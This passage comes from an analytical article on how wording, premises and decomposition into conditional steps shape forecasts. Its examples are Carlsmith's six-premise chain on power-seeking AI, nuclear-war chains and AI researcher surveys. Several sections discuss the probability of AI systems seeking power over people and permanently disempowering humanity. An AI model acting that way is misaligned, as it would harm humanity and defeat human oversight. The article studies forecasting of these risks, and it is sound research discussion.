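| Saw the pair, then said two other words | 56% | 2% |

Students who said one word nearly always said something different from the word they then judged, but this made surprisingly little difference. This seems to conflict with the baseball results, where thinking about one other plausible team brought the forecast back to normal. Koriat and colleagues suggest that the two tasks involve different kinds of thinking. Explaining why another team might win requires reasoning, and people can use the reasons to correct their first impression. Saying "house" in response to "chimney" takes no reasoning and doesn't make "smoke" feel any less natural. This account fits an older experiment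 by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in which people became less overconfident in their answers when they wrote down reasons why they might be wrong.

It is less clear whether conditional questions inflate forecasts more than unconditional ones do. The word-association experiments had no unconditional version for comparison, and people also overestimate outcomes when a question states no premise. In a 1997 study that Koriat and colleagues cite, separate groups each judged one of four election candidates' chances of winning. The average probability was 60%, when the four should have averaged 25%. If naming an outcome inflates both kinds of forecast, both could be too high in a survey without the difference between them being exaggerated.

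### Do people divide one probability by another?

People could answer a conditional question by dividing the joint probability by the probability of the premise. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, tested whether people's answers match this calculation. They showed 45 students sets of 20 coloured shapes, too briefly for them to count the shapes. The sets were repeated without the students' knowledge, and at different times the students estimated how many of the shapes were red, how many were red squares, and how many of the red ones were squares.

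When a third of the red shapes in a set were squares, the students' direct answers averaged 35%, but dividing each student's estimate for red squares by their estimate for red shapes gave an average of 70%. When the true figure was 89%, the division gave an impossible 103%. Much of the error came from overestimating specific combinations. For example, when red squares made up 10% of a set, students estimated 19%.

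The students' direct answers were accurate, so conditional questions don't always produce inflation. They were probably accurate because there are few ways to picture a red shape. Koriat and colleagues expect inflation when people can picture the condition in several ways, and people can picture "human-level AI exists" in far more ways than "the shape is red".

The third experiment used future events and 557 members of the public, recruited online. One question supposed that NASA and the European Space Agency would merge by 2030, and asked how likely it then was that people would set foot on Mars by 2050. Each person answered only one version of the question for each pair of events. Over 12 pairs, the averages were:

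| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Will the premise come true? | 46% |
| Will the premise and the outcome both come true? | 43% |
| Will the premise come true without the outcome? | 42% |
| Will the outcome come true if the premise does? | 45% |

The second and third answers should add up to the first, but they come to 85%. Differences between respondents can't explain this, because the averages would add up if each person's answers did. People gave each detailed combination nearly as much probability as the premise alone, a tendency known from research on support theory. Dividing the joint probability by that of the premise therefore gives an average conditional forecast of 91%, about twice what people say when asked directly.

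Researchers who calculate a conditional forecast from two other answers could therefore get a figure that their respondents would reject. The same doubt applies to dividing Rosenberg and colleagues' median probability of AI catastrophe by their median probability of powerful AI, although those forecasters judged "catastrophe" rather than a combination that spelled out both events. Zhao and colleagues got much closer to the direct answers by dividing the joint probability by the sum of the probabilities of the two combinations (43 ÷ 85, or about 50%). The two formulas are mathematically equivalent, but in this one the exaggeration affects the numerator and denominator alike. The close match doesn't prove that people do this calculation in their heads.

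### When supposing changes too little

People can also give a premise too little weight. In theory, someone who learns only that a premise is true should adopt the forecast she had already made conditional on it. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) compared learning with supposing by asking 60 students about Bill Clinton's results in the 1992 presidential election. A control group judged how likely Clinton was to have won a particular swing state or, in some rounds, to have lost it. A second group made the same judgment while supposing that he had got the same result in another named state. A third group looked up the other state's result on a website with the experimenter before answering.

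The control group's average was 51%. Students who supposed a result in another state averaged only 53%, while those who had seen the real result averaged 64%. Those who had seen the result were also more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.18. Those who only supposed it scored 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. In two experiments with packs of cards, supposing that a premise was true again led to less accurate answers than learning that it was true.

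Zhao, Crupi and colleagues suspect that the students couldn't imagine really believing the premise. They give the example of discovering that lions are roaming your neighbourhood, which would affect your other beliefs in ways that are hard to predict. Human-level AI may be similar. A respondent told to suppose that it exists could give much the same forecast as she would have given anyway. Her answer would then understate how much her forecast would change if human-level AI came to exist.

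This is compatible with the baseball experiment, because the fans spent time explaining the Expos' victory and then judged that same victory, whereas the students only had to keep one state's result in mind while judging another. If a survey asks for a quick number, its premise may affect the answers too little. Asking respondents to write out how the premise could come true risks too much carry-over.

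### How far the results apply to experts

Most of these participants were students, and many judged matters they had no special knowledge of. The baseball experiment comes closest to a test with experts. In the group that explained only an Expos victory, fans who did better on a baseball quiz gave the Expos lower probabilities (a correlation of −0.41). Hirt and Markman take this as a sign that knowledge limits the effect. However, each group had only about 19 people, and well-informed fans knew that the Phillies were leading the division, which was reason enough to give the Expos a lower probability.

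The experiment with fictional football teams gives better evidence, because the students could know only what the researchers told them about the teams. Students who knew a lot about football were again less affected by explaining a result than those who knew little. Hirt had found the same in earlier work with Sherman.

Specialists in AI risk have often spent years thinking about the outcomes in a survey, so imagining one for a few minutes should change their estimates less than it changes a student's. But football and baseball fans can learn which of their explanations tend to fail because they see hundreds of results every season, and nobody has had that kind of practice with human-level AI. Knowing how a system works may also make it easier to invent a convincing story about what it would do, and Koehler's account gives no reason to think that experts are immune to being persuaded by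 their own stories.

The size of the effects is even harder to transfer to expert forecasts. Koriat and colleagues say that word association is remote from most real predictions, and that others need to repeat the work with more realistic ones. A fivefold error about chimneys and smoke doesn't justify dividing an expert's 10% estimate of the risk of catastrophe by five.

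## Breaking a forecast into conditional steps

An expert who can't judge an outcome directly may find its parts easier. Decomposition means splitting one question into smaller ones and combining the answers by arithmetic. Take the expert who gives human-level AI a 50% chance of existing by 2040. She could work out her risk of an AI catastrophe in two ways:

- She can average over a related event, as she did to get 5.5% from her forecasts with and without human-level AI by 2040.
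- She can multiply along a chain of steps, judging each on the supposition that the earlier ones have happened. If she thinks that human-level AI would have a 40% chance of seeking power over people, and that this would lead to catastrophe 25% of the time, the chain gives 50% × 40% × 25% = 5%.

For a chain of three steps, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The product is a joint probability, so it leaves out catastrophes that come about in any other way.

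### Averaging over a related event

In *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) tested the averaging method in two experiments with graduate business students, who answered 32 general-knowledge questions. To judge whether Chile has more people than the Netherlands, for example, someone could first judge whether Santiago has more people than Amsterdam, then answer the main question on each supposition. The students filled in the questionnaire more than once, so the researchers could measure how much their answers varied. The averaged answers were more consistent and more accurate than the direct ones.

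Kleinmuntz and colleagues give two reasons. People's direct answers tend to be too close to 0% or 100%, and an average can't be more extreme than both figures that go into it. Averaging also lets random errors partly cancel.

How much they cancel depends on the related event. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derive a formula for the random error in a combined estimate from the characteristics of its parts. In a simple version, every answer an expert gives, direct or conditional, has an independent random error of about 10 percentage points. If q is the probability of the related event, and a and b are the probabilities of the outcome with and without it, the error in the combined estimate is roughly 10 × √(q² + (1 − q)² + (a − b)²) points. Including a small correction, this gives:

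| Chance of the related event | Outcome if it happens | Outcome if it doesn't | Error in the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 7.8 points |
| 90% | 60% | 30% | 9.6 points |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 11.5 points |

The method helps most when the related event is very uncertain. If the event is nearly certain, the expert is in effect making one estimate instead of averaging two. If the event almost settles the outcome, as in the last row, any error in her probability for the event produces an almost equally large error in the answer, and she would do better to estimate the outcome directly.

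These gains disappear if the errors aren't independent. Koriat and colleagues' word-association results suggest that the word "catastrophe" might inflate forecasts. If it inflates both conditional forecasts by 10 points, the average will also be 10 points too high, and it will look reassuringly stable if the researchers ask again.

### Estimating quantities in parts

The best-documented experiments on multiplying component estimates concern quantities rather than probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating components and multiplying them. They measured accuracy by an error ratio, which is 1 for a perfect answer and 2 for an answer that is half or double the true value.

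| Quantity | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
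| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition improved five of the six estimates of very large numbers and worsened three of the other four. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large numbers as about twentyfold, but they got this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios instead gives a typical improvement of about fourfold. They also reanalyzed two earlier studies and found large gains for all nine quantities that were both very large and very uncertain.

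The breakdowns for Argentine immigrants and bank failures failed because both relied on the US population, which many participants didn't know, so people replaced a moderately hard question with several hard ones. Errors in the same direction also compound. If two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

MacGregor and Armstrong recommend breaking a question into parts only when the target quantity is extreme and uncertain and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. They mention that very small numbers could also count as extreme, such as an American's chance of dying of botulism next year (about 1 in 100 million), but they didn't test any. If they are right, chains of conditional questions could help with forecasting unlikely catastrophes. However, it is not at all clear that anyone finds "misaligned AI disempowers humanity, given that it has already caused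 a trillion dollars of damage" easier to judge than the overall risk.

*Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) tested whether people give better probability distributions for figures from an almanac when they estimate the components first. Decomposition did not significantly improve the accuracy of the middle estimates or the calibration of the distributions, whether the experimenter or the participants chose the components. Direct estimates tended to be too low and decomposed ones too high, and the true value often fell below the 1st percentile of participants' distributions.

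None of these experiments tested the kind of chain that people use for AI risk or nuclear war, where each step either happens or doesn't. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* reports finding almost no such tests. The literature review it relies on mostly covers splitting time series, such as sales figures, into trend and seasonal parts. The paper estimates that four dedicated forecasters could run a small trial with 70 forecasts in under six hours.

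### Splitting an outcome into cases

An expert can also split a forecast into cases and add up their probabilities. For example, she might estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe as a single figure, or estimate the risks of war, engineered disease and loss of control separately. The sum should equal the single figure, but it is usually higher.

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students put the chance that an American death was due to natural causes at 58%. Students who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73%. Tversky and Koehler's support theory explains this by saying that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

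support(A) ÷ (support(A) + support(B))

Psychologists call spelling out the cases in A "unpacking". It reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid, so it tends to raise A's support even though A hasn't changed. This can make estimates more accurate. Over 90% of American deaths were natural, so the students with the longer list came closer to the true figure.

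Experts also give a group of causes a higher probability when some of those causes are listed by name. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed car mechanics different versions of a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to list the ways a system could fail, for a car that won't start. The mechanics gave a 22% probability to causes other than the battery, the fuel system and the engine. When the tree named some of those other causes, such as the starting and ignition systems, their total probability doubled to 44%. Even professionals didn't notice how much the shorter tree left out.

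The number of categories itself affects the probabilities people give. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that these probabilities lean towards an equal share for every listed option, a bias they call partition dependence. They suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

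As a rough illustration, suppose a respondent believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but her answer is a weighted average, with one-fifth of the weight on an equal split among the options and four-fifths on her belief. If the options are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", she will say 18%. If "catastrophe" is one of five options, from extremely good to extremely bad, she will say 12%. If the survey then divides catastrophe into three kinds, making seven options, her answers for those three will add up to about 17%.

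### Long chains

A question about a single step of a chain can usually be answered yes or no, so the same bias would pull the estimate for each step towards 50%. In a long chain of likely steps, these errors compound. Six steps that each have a 95% chance have a joint probability of 74%. If the respondent above answers 86% for each, the product is 40%.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky advises against using long chains of conditional steps because he considers them so misleading. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction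 markets gave him about 75%.

Yudkowsky accepts that 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in August 2015, but he objects to the figures for the later stages. Silver seems to have judged them as if Trump were still the candidate he was in August, when he should have imagined a candidate who had already won four times against expectations. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues found the same failure to suppose a premise thoroughly enough in their election experiment, and here it is repeated at every stage.

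A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's post gives another example, from an estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. The estimate had about 30 steps, and those up to a person being successfully frozen and kept frozen had a joint probability of about 3%. The reader points out that if all of those earlier steps went well, a likely explanation is that cryonics had become a big and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that someone develops the technology to revive people.

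Yudkowsky adds that people forget other routes to the outcome, and that a motivated sceptic can always list more stages. *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid the contested convention that made up the sixth, so the sixth stage was unnecessary.

Critics of the argument reply that "fallacy" is the wrong word, since multiplying conditional probabilities is correct and only the numbers can be wrong. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post recalls that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, routinely used chains of conditional probabilities. One nomination is also not enough to show that such chains generally produce estimates that are too low, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

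Direct estimates of a whole scenario can be biased too. People often overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, and Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) found in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* that more experience with the separate events didn't correct this. If multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a lower number than someone's direct estimate, the lower number may therefore be the better estimate.

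A pull towards 50% can also make the product too high when the steps are unlikely. Three steps with a 10% chance each have a joint probability of 0.1%. A respondent who moves each estimate one-fifth of the way towards 50% would give each step 18%, and get a product of almost 0.6%. Yudkowsky's warning applies best to chains of likely steps, and to steps that become likely once the earlier ones have happened.

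### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain in the study of AI risk comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report Joseph Carlsmith (2021) wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Open Philanthropy later collected estimates for the same premises from a dozen reviewers, and paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect them from superforecasters. The table compares Carlsmith's original figures with the superforecasters' medians from May 2023 and with those of two reviewers at opposite extremes, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

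| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
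| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith's 5% is unconditional with respect to the technology, since it accounts for the 35% chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. Dividing 5% by the remaining 65% gives a probability of about 8% if the systems can be built by then.

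He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but left the original six figures in the report. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Carlsmith agrees that, in a long chain, people may not properly imagine the earlier premises being true and may avoid very high probabilities, but he replies that a direct forecast can hide how many things have to happen. He also restated the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and had tried to keep his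 numbers consistent.

The superforecasters' answers are more informative about the source of the disagreement. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. They were far less worried about the last three, whose probabilities multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him. The largest difference is on the fifth premise, where he thought complete disempowerment was eight times as likely as they did. Carlsmith is less inclined to defer to forecasters on the sixth because he regards it as largely a question of ethics.

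Their overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians. Some of the gap may be arithmetic, since multiplying a group's medians doesn't necessarily give the median of its members' own products. The rest could come from the biases Yudkowsky describes, or from overestimating a combination of events when judging it directly, and we can't separate the two using the medians alone.

The forecasts also depended on how the technology was defined. The same superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 40% chance of existing by 2070, half their figure for Carlsmith's first premise, which used his own definition of the systems. If AGI exists by then, they put the chance that it gets out of control and causes an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 2.4%, although this allows 130 more years for the catastrophe than Carlsmith's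 premises do and includes other ways for AGI to get out of control.

Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because of the third and fifth premises. Kokotajlo gives every premise a higher probability than Carlsmith does. Each is at most 2.4 times Carlsmith's, but their product is more than eight times as large. His overall estimate, 65%, is higher than that product, partly because he shares the worry about long chains of premises.

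Nate Soares, another reviewer with that worry, merged some of the premises and arrived at over 77%. He also argued that it is survival that requires many things to go right. Listing those things would reverse any bias in long chains. For example, someone who names six conditions for a good future and gives each an 80% chance will give humanity only a 26% chance of meeting them all.

The same problem can arise with safeguards. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) criticises a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which AI destroys humanity only if several layers of protection all fail. Grossi argues that someone with no idea how likely each failure is should still expect a higher total risk than the model first suggests, because of how the layers are related. Four independent layers, each with a 50% chance of failing, would all fail about 6% of the time. If the first failure raised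 the chance of each later one to 80%, they would all fail 26% of the time.

### Using a distribution for each step

Carlsmith gave each step a single probability and multiplied them. Alex Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* instead uses a distribution of probabilities for each step, built from a survey of people's answers to Carlsmith's steps. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, well below what most respondents' answers implied. Bates also argues that "means are misleading" here, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

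A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a chain has three steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 90% | Number of combinations | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

In seven of the eight combinations the risk is below 9%, because one low step makes the whole product small. The mean is 12.5%, the same as assigning 50% to each step and multiplying. Bates summarises the combinations by the geometric mean of odds, which gives 3.2%. For a yes-or-no outcome, this method is the same as geometric pooling.

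Critics objected that someone who is unsure which combination is true should use the mean. If the eight combinations were sealed boxes and a person had to open one at random, the chance of disaster would be 12.5%, even if many of the boxes were fairly safe. On this view, Bates must accept either that the survey respondents' conditional probabilities were too high or that the overall risk is above 1.6%. Bates accepted that the probabilities were too high, arguing that a single figure does not reflect the respondent's uncertainty about it.

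That reply isn't convincing for one person's beliefs, because a respondent who is torn between 10% and 90% for a step and says 50% has already taken the uncertainty into account. Pooling several experts' forecasts is a different problem, for which many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. The distribution is still useful, because a government can use it to estimate how much it could gain by finding out which kind of world it is in.

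Drawing the steps independently also assumes that a high value for one doesn't make high values for the others more likely. If the three steps in the example always had the same value, all 10% or all 90%, the mean risk would be 36.5% instead of 12.5%. Real opinions seem to lie between these two cases. Kokotajlo, for example, gives every premise a higher probability than Carlsmith does. Bates's essay also keeps Carlsmith's six steps fixed, so the 1.6% doesn't account for uncertainty about whether they are the right ones.

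### Nuclear war over Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, forecasters used chains to decide whether people should leave major cities. Samotsvety (2022), a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, combined the views of eight forecasters in March:

- a 0.067% chance of nuclear war between NATO and Russia in the next month
- an 18% chance that a weapon would then hit London
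- a 25% chance that a well-informed resident wouldn't get out in time
- a 78% chance that the explosion would kill someone who had stayed.

The product is 24 in a million, and the group didn't recommend leaving.

In October, as Russia was losing ground, Samotsvety (2022) published a new chain that began with Russian use of a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. On 9 October the physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of an imminent major nuclear war between the US and Russia at one in six, "about the same as losing in Russian roulette", as Futurism reported. Tegmark's chain started at the same point. The Samotsvety figures below allow up to a year for each step:

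| | Samotsvety | Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 16% | 30% |
| Next step | 9.6%: nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine | 80%: NATO attacks Russia with conventional weapons |
| Last step | 23%: London is hit | 70%: all-out nuclear war |
| Last two steps together | 2.2% | 56% |
| Whole chain | 0.36% | 17% |

Tegmark's result is about 46 times Samotsvety's, and their different estimates of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in the first place explain little of this gap. Replacing Tegmark's 30% with Samotsvety's 16% lowers his result only from 17% to 9%, and the reverse substitution raises Samotsvety's only from 0.36% to 0.67%. The largest difference, a factor of about six, is in what happens once Russia has used a weapon. Tegmark gives a 56% chance of all-out war, while Samotsvety gives a 9.6% chance of any nuclear conflict outside Ukraine.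 Most of the remainder, a factor of about four, arises because Samotsvety thought a wider nuclear conflict would probably spare London, whereas Tegmark's chain goes straight to all-out war.

The comparison is inexact because Tegmark gave no deadline and was not forecasting an attack on London specifically. But the disagreement about escalation is too large to be explained by different definitions. Tegmark expected NATO to carry out its leaders' threats of a forceful response, and took the history of nuclear near misses as evidence that both sides are bad at backing down. Several of Samotsvety's forecasters thought that attacking NATO would be suicidal for Russia, and that everyone would look for a way to avoid further escalation.

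Samotsvety's members also disagreed with each other about this step. Their estimates of the chance that nuclear conflict would spread within a year ran from 0.001% to 40%, so even the highest was below Tegmark's. One member said that they could partly model the present situation, but would be in unknown territory once someone had broken the taboo on using nuclear weapons. The forecasters therefore had little basis for judging the step that mattered most to the result.

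Samotsvety also compared its chain with a direct forecast. With up to a month for each step, the chain gave 5.3% × 2.5% × 14%, or 0.019%. The forecasters' direct estimate of the chance that London would be hit in October was 0.066%, more than three times as high. The chain leaves out attacks on London that don't begin with a weapon in Ukraine, but the group put the chance of those at only about 0.006%. The chain also allowed more time than the direct question, which should have made its estimate higher. Nuño Sempere, who wrote up the results, regards a threefold difference as fairly normal for such unlikely events and would give more weight to the chain. Yudkowsky's argument would be a reason to prefer the direct forecast.

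Where a disagreement shows up also depends on how the forecasters divide the chain. In March the nuclear-policy expert Peter Scoblic had given, with heavy caveats, a 5% chance of a NATO–Russia nuclear exchange within a month and a 65% chance that London would then be hit. Scoblic's first figure is 75 times Samotsvety's, and the second is less than four times Samotsvety's. But an exchange could begin with or without the use of a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and the March chain treated both routes as a single step. We therefore can't tell from it whether Scoblic saw a higher chance than Samotsvety did of Russia using a nuclear weapon or, like Tegmark, expected the war to spread once it had.

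## Wording experiments inside surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers have taken part in wording experiments too, because the organisation AI Impacts builds them into its surveys. Since 2016, it has questioned people who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace and colleagues report on its 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, and on the larger 2023 survey discussed earlier. The forecasts are now out of date, but the effects of the wording are still good evidence about how experts answer such questions.

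The survey software gave different versions of a question to random groups of respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Random groups of this size should hold much the same opinions on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the question. But if two versions differ in several ways, random assignment can't show which difference mattered.

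### Every task or every occupation

In 2023, 1,714 respondents forecast when HLMI would be feasible. Another question, with 774 usable answers, asked about full automation of labour (FAOL). These were the combined forecasts:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL are 69 years apart, and in the 2022 survey they were 104 years apart. Yet occupations consist largely of tasks, so HLMI should bring FAOL with it, or nearly so.

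Grace and colleagues don't know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before answering, the FAOL group had forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.

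The premise about science probably explains only a small part of the gap. A straight line between the two HLMI figures gives a probability of about 30% by 2037, compared with 10% for FAOL. If both questions described the same event and differed only in the premise, respondents would have to believe that wars or other disruptions would prevent two-thirds of the arrivals otherwise expected by 2037. That would be very pessimistic for a period of 14 years.

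The questions about single occupations are a more promising explanation. Someone who has just picked a job that machines will find especially hard has a concrete obstacle in mind when estimating when every job will be automated. HLMI also requires machines to master the hardest task, but the HLMI question didn't ask anyone to think of one. The exercise may have made the FAOL group's estimates too late, or its absence may have made the HLMI group's estimates too early.

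A third estimate is closer to the HLMI date. Respondents reported how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they joined it, and extending those rates gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This weakly supports the earlier date, since areas such as reinforcement learning don't add up to all human work. A better test would add the premise about science for a random half of the FAOL group and drop the questions about single occupations for another random half.

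### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

For every milestone, half of the respondents said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure was 40, a mistake in an earlier survey that AI Impacts kept for consistency.)

Both versions ask about the same curve, and for HLMI both state the same premise. But the half of the researchers randomly assigned to name years gave HLMI an even chance within 17 years, while the half assigned to give probabilities reached an even chance only after 34 years. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. They combine the two versions with equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate.

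This doubling makes the fourfold gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts less surprising. It came from a change of format that left the meaning the same, whereas the HLMI and FAOL questions have different definitions, premises and lead-ins.

Misreading may explain some of the doubling. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell over longer periods, which is impossible because each period includes the shorter ones. Some of these people may have read "within 20 years" as "between 10 and 20 years from now". Others could have made the same mistake undetected because their figures rose. For example, someone who misread the question this way and entered 20%, 30% and 50% for HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years would mean that it has an even chance within 20 years and is certain within 40. The survey would record an even chance only at 40 years.

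A question with a counterfactual premise also seems to have confused respondents. They had to imagine that AI had received only half as much funding, or half as much of some other input, over the past decade, and estimate how much less progress there would have been. Grace and colleagues got more answers of 0% or 100% than they expected, and they take this as a sign of possible misunderstanding.

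Some changes of wording made almost no difference. One question asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave four examples of it. In 2023, half of the respondents saw a fifth example, about bias in AI models, and their answers were almost identical to everyone else's. The respondents had also read a definition of safety research, so the extra example may have told them little.

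### Questions that assume HLMI

All respondents received the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. Over the same period, the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2047.

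Conditional forecasts should stay about the same if researchers have learned that AI is advancing faster but little about its consequences. However, a median can stay at a round number such as 5% while many individual answers change. The mean probability for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

Each respondent also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. None of the three mentioned HLMI. Here "extinction" is short for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

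| Question in 2023 | Stated premise | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact is "extremely bad" | HLMI will exist | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction | None | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction | None | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction within 100 years | None | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which the medians support but the means don't. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI could cause extinction only if HLMI exists, and that extinction would be extremely bad. Her unconditional probability of extinction then can't be higher than her probability of extremely bad outcomes given HLMI. Since this limit applies to each such researcher, it also applies to the average of a group of them.

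AI short of HLMI could also cause extinction, for example by helping someone design a virus, but the risk would have to be remarkably large to explain the gap between the two mean answers. Suppose one respondent gives both answers, 9% with the premise and 16.2% without it, and thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing. Futures with HLMI contribute at most 0.8 × 9% = 7.2 percentage points. The other nine points have to come from the 20% of futures without HLMI, so she must put the risk of extinction in those futures at 45%, which would make weaker AI five times as dangerous as HLMI.

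The two means were much closer in 2022, at 14% for the conditional question and 15.7% for the unconditional one. A year later, the conditional mean had fallen five percentage points, while the unconditional mean had barely changed. Coherent respondents could produce this pattern only by becoming more confident that HLMI will exist or more worried about AI that falls short of it. Neither change could plausibly explain the whole pattern.

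### Differences besides the premise

The surveys do not cleanly test how assuming HLMI affects researchers' answers, because no randomly assigned group answered the question about long-run impact without that premise. The questions also differ in other ways, so comparing their results does not show that assuming HLMI makes researchers less worried.

The outcomes in the two questions don't match exactly. A researcher might expect AI to permanently replace humans in making every important decision, and to look after people well. She could count this as severe disempowerment but call the overall impact good, which would make her unconditional answer higher without any incoherence. "Extremely bad" could also cover outcomes other than extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship. This should make the conditional answer higher, but it was lower. AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear which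 outcomes respondents had in mind, and that some of them wrote in risks other than extinction.

The format may matter more than either definition. The conditional question asked for the probabilities of five outcomes, which had to add up to 100%, whereas each extinction question asked for a single probability. Fox and Clemen found that people lean towards giving every option an equal share, and a question about a single event has in effect two options. If the researchers believed the risk was 7.75% but gave one-fifth of the weight to equal shares, they would answer 16.2% to the single question and 10.2% to the one with five options. The actual means were 16.2% and 9%, so a bias of this kind could produce most of the gap even if the premise had no effect.

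The version with a time limit is easier to reconcile with the others. Extinction within 100 years can't be more likely than extinction at any time, and the mean estimate was slightly lower, at 14.4% compared with 16.2%. Taken literally, these figures imply that 89% of the risk falls in the next century. That is reasonable for people who expect HLMI by 2047, but respondents may also have paid little attention to the deadline.

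### Loss of control

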